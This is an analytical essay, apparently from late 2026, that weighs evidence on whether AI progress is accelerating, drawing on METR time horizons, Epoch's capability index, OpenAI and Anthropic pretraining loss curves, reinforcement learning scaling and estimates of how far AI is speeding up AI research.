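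*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about this one model spans more than a year of progress, even if time horizons double every 3.6 months.

In May 2026, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours, again with a wide interval. It also put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Readers could no longer tell from the chart whether the pace was rising, falling or staying the same.

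In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. By March, even with the wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's estimate, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It tested public models on skills that matter for AI research and development, adding some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended. Alongside time horizons, METR used MCI, its own capability index. A capability index can in principle compare models on tasks that nobody has timed, because it estimates difficulty from the models' results. This is useful when tasks are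 so long that timing several people on each would be slow and expensive.

The new results point to continued rapid growth. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

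A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra appeared about ten months later. In that time, the record would have risen to about 13 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 34 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a 40-hour working week is much closer to 34 hours. The comparison is loose, because METR used different tasks for the two models and people have not been timed on many of the longest ones.

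### Are the gains limited to code and mathematics?

Epoch AI itself acknowledges that much of the evidence for acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because training can reward a correct answer automatically, and developers have worked especially hard on both subjects. The same acceleration may not have happened in law, management or scientific judgement.

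METR's November update included some tasks of this less tidy kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

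These results show that models are weak at such tasks, but not how fast they are improving. If every model fails a test, the scores hide any progress, as they also do when a test is saturated. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also close to zero when it launched, but rose steeply only months later. METR would need to repeat the judgement tasks with several generations of models to find a trend.

METR found similar exponential growth in domains outside its main set of tasks, although the time horizons were very different. This is good evidence that programming is not the only skill improving. It does less to address Epoch AI's caveat, because a trend can be exponential without having sped up in 2024.

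WeirdML V2 complicates the objection, because it tests programming and a computer checks the results, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. If so, the acceleration may apply mainly to the conditions in which developers train their models, rather than to all tasks with checkable answers. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real acceleration.

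Critics also point out that passing a test doesn't show that an AI can do useful work. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

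Like errors in the task times, a shortfall of this kind lowers the estimated pace only if it is growing.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is widening. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that Naam derives from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but comparing growth rates, and not just levels, is the right way to test whether the gap is widening.

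### How much depends on a few models?

Epoch AI's two ECI trends are based on 23 models, 13 with reasoning and 10 without, so a single model can have a large influence on them. The most important is GPT-4, the first model in the slower trend.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set a new record of 126.5 almost a year later. Over the next twelve months, the record for non-reasoning models rose 11 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a year of almost no progress with a year in which non-reasoning models improved nearly as fast as reasoning models have since.

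This pattern suggests that progress sped up in early 2024, months before the first reasoning model. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also dates the change in the ECI to early 2024. People may therefore be crediting reasoning with an acceleration that began without it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is not clean, because developers also increased inference compute and used more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

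Another possibility is that GPT-4's score on the index is too high. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the record for non-reasoning models would have risen by 8 to 9 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the acceleration would be noticeably smaller.

Epoch AI tested how much its April results depended on individual models by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the period at a time, and ranking the curves again. It treated any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of these trials as a serious rival to the winner. Several accelerating curves met this threshold, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. The case for some acceleration is stronger, because it does not depend on which of these curves is correct.

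### Do new versions of the tests change the trend?

Researchers replace tests that become too easy for models, and a new version can have a different scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked how well the public record supports forecasts of AI progress. The audit covered 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026.

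Seven of the systems had time horizons on both METR's original tasks and Time Horizon 1.1. Costa compared the two sets of figures on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206, meaning that each doubling of a time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Changing versions would therefore shorten a doubling time by about a sixth even if the models stayed the same. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by nearly the same proportion in January 2026, from 109 days to 89.

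This affects the comparison between the seven-month and 3.5-month figures, because the first comes from the old version and the second from the new one. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the test software. If Costa's slope also held for the older models, the seven-month figure would fall to 5.8 months, and the acceleration would be about 1.7-fold instead of twofold.

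This correction is real but does not remove the acceleration. A change of version could explain the whole acceleration only if the slope were 2, and Costa's 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39. The slope is uncertain because the estimate rests on just seven systems. Costa estimates that researchers would need to test about 31 systems on both versions to reliably detect a 10% difference.

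Errors in the human times have a similarly limited effect on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for failed attempts by people and for tasks that only a few people tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

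ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would have taken longer if the people who did the short tasks had done them too, so METR would be underestimating how fast time horizons grow.

### Could both measures be wrong in the same way?

The ECI and time horizons agree closely. In an Epoch AI analysis, models' ECI-style capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their time horizons. This agreement is reassuring only if errors in the two measures would have different causes.

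The two measures are not fully independent, because they rate many of the same models and rely heavily on tasks on which developers have tried to improve their models. The research built on them is also concentrated, with 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in Costa's audit coming from METR's time horizons. Costa points out that these are useful observations but do not count as 52 independent confirmations.

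In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis suggested that the bend in 2024 might come from new benchmarks that favour reasoning models or from the join between METR's short and long tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty between two and 30 minutes, which gives some support to the second suggestion. But a problem in that range cannot explain the later rise in the record, from 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time would have been about five months, still shorter than seven.

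The suggestion about new benchmarks is harder to rule out, because the mathematics index could have the same problem as the ECI. Researchers could test the suggestion by giving old and new models the same large set of questions, chosen without regard to whether reasoning models do well on them. If the results showed no bend, the choice of benchmarks would be the likely cause of the original one.

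Another explanation fits all four of Epoch AI's metrics. Developers may have become much better at training models for the work that most tests contain, which is long problems in code and mathematics with tools available and answers that a program can check. Progress would then accelerate on the ECI, on time horizons and in mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2. The acceleration would be real, but it might not apply equally to everything else people want AI to do.

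## What does the fall in pretraining loss in 2026 show?

The ECI and time horizons measure finished models, so they cannot separate what a model learned in pretraining from what reinforcement learning added. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so it reflects pretraining alone. Companies rarely publish this loss, but OpenAI and Anthropic both released their records in late 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026, while the ECI kept rising at its old pace.

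### How researchers calculate the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers measure its loss on text it has not seen. They take the negative natural logarithm, −ln p, of the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The table adds invented probabilities for two models.

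| Token to predict | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 25% | 1.39 | 25% | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 4% | 3.22 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.76 | | 2.30 |

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. The perplexity is 16 for model A and 10 for model B. Model B's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among ten equally likely tokens.

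In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor. A good predictor can compress text by giving short codes to the tokens it expects. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Pachocki argues that most other AI techniques only use the intelligence that pretraining creates.

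### A floor, and a law of shrinking gains

Unlike a benchmark, loss has no maximum score, but it has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. If a story includes the roll of a fair die, the best possible model gives the right number a probability of one sixth, and its loss on that token is 1.79. The floor for a whole body of text is the average of this unavoidable loss over its tokens, and nobody knows its exact value for real text.

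Researchers have found that loss approaches its floor along a power law, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/Cᵅ

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the floor. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the gap between the loss and the floor by the same fraction. In this invented example, the floor is 0.50 and the fraction is a fifth.

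| Training compute | Distance to the floor | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.900 | |
| 10 | 0.320 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.756 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.205 | 0.705 | 0.051 |

If a company multiplied its compute by ten every year, its models' pretraining loss would fall by less each year. For the loss to fall faster, compute would have to grow faster than exponentially, or something else would have to change.

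Better data and training methods can have the same effect as more compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public data and the published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times as much compute, and better methods as 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times as much compute over six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything.

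### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's code that it had kept out of training. The news site overfeed.news gives some of the figures in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column below is e raised to minus the loss, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token.

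| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences in loss compound over long passages. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 is about three million times as likely to produce the exact text as one with a loss of 0.91.

Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit left out the most recent point, an unreleased internal model. The steep line covers only about nine months, so its slope is uncertain. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits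 the trend, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier period was so slow. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.09 in four years, hardly more than the 0.08 fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 did better, probably because it was larger, and steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

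The slower line is therefore an average of one big improvement and a long stall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4, so the loss fell by about 0.08 a year between those two models. The pace in 2026 was about twice as fast as that, not seven times as fast.

Sutskever was right about OpenAI's base models when he said in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, but the plateau was temporary. Raschka maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving and was merely "boring", and he takes the new figures as confirmation.

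### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the amount of test text is small.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the loss figures. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not allow for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it splits the same text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose the values of −ln p for a piece of code add up to 90. The loss is 0.90 if the code is split into 100 tokens and about 0.95 if it is split into 95, although the model predicts the code equally well. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they are relative to GPT-4, and progress would seem to have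 stalled more than it did. The tokenizer could not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

Ord also objects that OpenAI tested its models on code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss could fall more on code than on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tests this objection by measuring the loss of 19 open-weight (downloadable) models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly affected the results. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's test set contains only one company's code. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of that code, newer models might predict it better because it resembles their own output.

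### Two years of progress at once

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the sudden fall is mostly delayed progress and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its report. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend in METR's chart coincides with a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

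Throughout the stall, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept buying chips. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all those improvements and also train much larger models. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, according to gw, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. That left time for one or more further increases in scale, especially if the runs overlapped. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", but does not claim it is certain.

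The invented scaling law shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one company multiplies its compute by ten every year, and its loss falls from 0.900 to 0.820, 0.756 and then 0.705 over three years. A second company buys the same chips but is stuck at 0.900 for two years. In the third year it solves its problems, uses all its compute and also reaches 0.705. Its loss falls by 0.195 that year, nearly four times the first company's fall. The following year, both companies' losses fall by only 0.041.

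OpenAI's figures are consistent with this account. If the loss had kept falling by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, it would have been about 0.63 by September 2026, when OpenAI published its Millennium Prize solution. The model that began to produce such results had a loss of about 0.76. So even after the sudden fall, the loss was still above its early trend, though the scaling law implies that some slowing was likely anyway.

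The stall was also partly a choice, since OpenAI relied on reasoning instead of a larger base model for GPT-5. Released models reflect what a company decided to build, and it may have been able to train a much better base model.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI found unusually good data or training methods in 2026, perhaps with help from AI. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of time, which would help to distinguish these explanations. If the recent models were better only because they were trained with more compute, they would lie on the same scaling curve as the older ones, whereas better data or methods would put them below it.

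Pretraining losses in 2027 will be a further test. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If the cause is a lasting change in the speed of research, the fall should continue at about its present rate.

These possibilities imply very different dates for the next advances. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five months at the rate since February 2026, but in around three years at the earlier rate. The range is also partly a guess. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

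### Does Anthropic's loss show the same break?

Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is much lower than that of its predecessors.

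Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company tests its models on its own text.

This comparison gives gw's explanation some support, because a company that had not stalled would have no backlog, and its loss should show a weaker break or none. But if Anthropic's loss did begin to fall faster, delayed progress at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. Both companies may have benefited from the same advances in data, methods or chips.

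Raw compute was probably not the main reason for Anthropic's improvement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, is quoted by 机器之心 as saying that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and many with far fewer. If training compute had kept growing as it did across earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations. McCandlish's statement does not cover the three unreleased models, which may have used more.

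### Why Kaplan objects to a limit based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to propose a safety measure in which AI companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Japanese site oaoage summarises these drawbacks in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

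Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the next two versions had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

Companies could also change the figure without changing what a model can do, for example by altering the training mix or the format of the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing it. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the test text makes the loss infinite, however capable the model is.

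Finally, a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train models. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

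Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved. On these figures, even a strict limit on loss would only about halve the pace of progress. The 95% confidence interval for the share of progress that would continue is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

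### Why the capability indices show no break

OpenAI's models show how far loss and capability can diverge. The table combines the losses and AECI scores that oaoage reports with ECI scores that Epoch AI published earlier.

| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet their AECI scores are 22 points apart, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below both reasoning models.

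These figures explain how capability could rise quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, but not why the ECI and METR's index, MCI, did not start rising faster when the loss began to fall in 2026.

By a rough calculation, the fall in pretraining loss should have raised the ECI much faster than it did. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored about ten points higher on AECI without the reasoning training used for o1 and o3. If every fall of 0.028 added ten points, a fall of 0.156 a year would add more than 50 points a year, but the ECI has kept rising by about 15 points a year. One pair of models is a poor basis for this estimate, and the effect of a given fall in loss may change along the scale, but the gap is too large for small errors to explain.

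Comparing one company's loss with the best score in the whole industry could hide some of the effect, because faster improvement at OpenAI raises the best score only when OpenAI's models set it. nostalgebraist (2024) looked at ECI scores company by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that is still active. OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their rate of improvement once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025.

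OpenAI's speed-up came while its loss was flat, at about the time it introduced reasoning models. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause but came later, when the company began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. If so, reinforcement learning raised both companies' scores, and the fall in OpenAI's loss has not yet produced a similar jump.

In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that can check its work and try another approach gains more from writing at length than one that keeps repeating the same steps. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. Models can use output tokens flexibly in both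 indices, so the scores reflect this skill as well as the quality of the base model.

METR's researchers suggest that the balance between gains from better base models and gains from better use of output tokens has varied over time at OpenAI. For example, suppose a capability index rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, nearly all of the gain might have come from better use of output tokens. In 2026, ten points might have come from a better base model and five from better use of tokens. Pretraining loss would then break sharply from its earlier trend, even though the index rose in a straight line.

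METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. The weak point of the hypothesis is that it requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up by about the same amount. That need not be a coincidence, since a company has a limited number of chips and researchers, and those it uses for pretraining are not available for reinforcement learning. OpenAI made the opposite choice when it built GPT-5, favoring reinforcement learning over pretraining.

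Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same problems with a tight limit on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should follow the loss more closely, rising little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and rapidly in 2026. The test would be imperfect because reinforcement learning also improves short answers. If scores under the limit rose no faster in 2026 than before, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code would seem to matter less than its size suggests.

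## What sets the pace, and is AI now speeding up its own development?

If pretraining and reinforcement learning compete for the same chips and researchers, the pace of AI depends on how long each can keep producing gains. Developers can increase some inputs every year for as long as someone pays. Other inputs produced a large gain because they grew from almost nothing, which can happen only once. AI itself may now be another input, since models do a growing share of the work of developing new models.

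### Chips and methods

Developers have been increasing training compute for longer than any other input. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. The world's AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year, so runs that kept growing at the old rate would use a larger share of it each year. Todd noted in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the price of compute had just risen 30% in four months, after historically falling about 30% a year.

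Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply a slower gain of about 1.9-fold a year. Each improvement provides a one-time gain, but researchers can keep finding new ones if their efforts grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

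Better methods seem to have mattered a lot in 2026. According to 机器之心, some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier.

### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly in 2024 and 2025 because it had been a small part of training. If a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 units to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100.

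| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Total | Share of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 91% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 9% to total compute, while the last makes the total 5.5 times as large. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the compute, its compute can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

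Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration since 2024 may be temporary, because developers were scaling up expensive methods from very low baselines. Popst also says the ECI sped up at least 18 months before coding models began to help researchers. If so, AI's help with research cannot explain the original acceleration.

### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models also improved by writing more before they answered. Ord argued in 2025 that this accounted for much of their gain, and that reinforcement learning on its own scaled poorly. In OpenAI's charts, o1's score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute rose a hundredfold. Ord estimated from the charts that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

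A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but longer thinking adds a cost every time someone uses the model. If an answer costs one cent, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises the price to a dollar, and a second hundredfold increase raises it to $100. Ord has argued that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports part of this argument. It measured time horizons when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found that these horizons took about twice as long to double as those on software tasks where models can reason in writing. Redwood Research concludes that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. But time horizons without it still doubled about once a year, so the models must also have improved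 in other ways.

The main reply to Ord is that a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, so expensive thinking gets next year's results early. An experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments, fits this reply. They made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model then needed about 28% less computing time to reach a given result, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress, although the 95% confidence interval includes no benefit. Its runs cost 53% more. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did at least as well without the extra thinking, and for less money.

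Another reply is that longer thinking and reinforcement learning are not separate sources of progress, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra time well. This weakens any attempt to divide the credit between the two, but longer answers still cost just as much to produce.

### A slowdown that has not arrived

*METR Time Horizons*, the early 2026 post that put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. In one scenario, the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026.

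There was no sign of this by early December. The latest estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and the ECI was still rising by about 15 points a year. The prediction has another year to run, but the scenario of a full return to the old pace by the end of 2026 looks wrong.

The reasoning behind the prediction may still have been sound. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that developers may be unable to double it again. In that case, something else must have made up for the slower growth in reinforcement learning. One candidate is the return of large gains from pretraining, which appear in OpenAI's falling loss. Another is that AI has begun to speed up research.

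### When does help from AI cause lasting acceleration?

A simple model shows when using better AI to speed up AI research leads to lasting acceleration. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to develop an AI model, each generation requires twice as much research as the one before, and the number of researchers stays the same. If each generation of AI makes research s times as fast as it was with the previous generation, each generation takes 2/s times as long to develop as the one before.

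| Effect of AI on the speed of research | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| Doubles it once | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Doubles it with every generation | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Triples it with every generation | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

If AI doubles the speed of research once, every later generation takes half as long as it would have, but each still takes longer than the last. AI has to help more with each generation to keep the intervals from lengthening, and they shorten only if its help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In practice, companies also hire people and buy chips, which is how they kept a steady pace before AI could help.

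Research gets harder, as the NanoGPT speedrun shows on a small scale. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Contestants cut the record from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes in January 2025, but only to about two and a half by September. The early progress also shows that people can improve very quickly on a neglected problem with little help from AI, so a sudden improvement doesn't prove that AI caused it.

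Taken literally, the last row of the table implies infinitely many generations in 36 months. That is impossible, because large training runs take months and experiments need chips. At some point, the parts of research that AI cannot speed up must limit the pace.

### Can faster researchers make up for scarce chips?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both people and experiments. In Cotra's model the two matter equally, so making people nine times as fast makes methods improve only three times as fast, the square root of nine.

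Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Months of rapid progress have used up the easier ideas, so they may now have to work about ten times as fast.

The square root assumes that people who think faster can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by planning each experiment more carefully. A stricter assumption is that half the time is spent on experiments that nobody can shorten. If people do the other half of the work s times as fast, methods improve 1/(½ + ½/s) times as fast.

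| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of methods if thinking can replace some experiments | Speed-up of methods if half the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2 |

The two assumptions give similar results while AI helps only a little, so experience so far is weak evidence for which is right. The results differ greatly once AI helps more. Under the stricter assumption, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the rate at which methods improve.

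Nobody knows exactly how much faster AI makes researchers. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and an average of 4 times for the later Mythos model. Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which would have raised the overall pace of progress by only about 20%. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a figure of 4 would require AI to be as useful as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings. In spring 2026 Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

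*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff put the figure at about 12 times on average for Anthropic's best internal model. On Cotra's assumptions, that would be enough to double the pace. But staff voted with emoji in informal polls, and Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The improvement was larger on the narrower task of making training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Such code is easy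 to test, so these results show little about harder research decisions.

At OpenAI, researchers' use of tokens rose by about 900% between July and November 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher hardly increased. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) takes this as evidence that AI is speeding up research less than people think. It could also mean that the supply of chips limits the number of experiments, in which case AI would help mainly by choosing better experiments.

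### Can AI choose good experiments?

TasteVal measures that skill with eight research problems, such as selecting data for pretraining or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always writes the code. This separates judgement from programming ability. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the problems under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best expert on each problem.

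Each attempt could use one H100 graphics chip for up to 40 hours. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2, because its better choice of experiments was as useful as a chip twice as fast.

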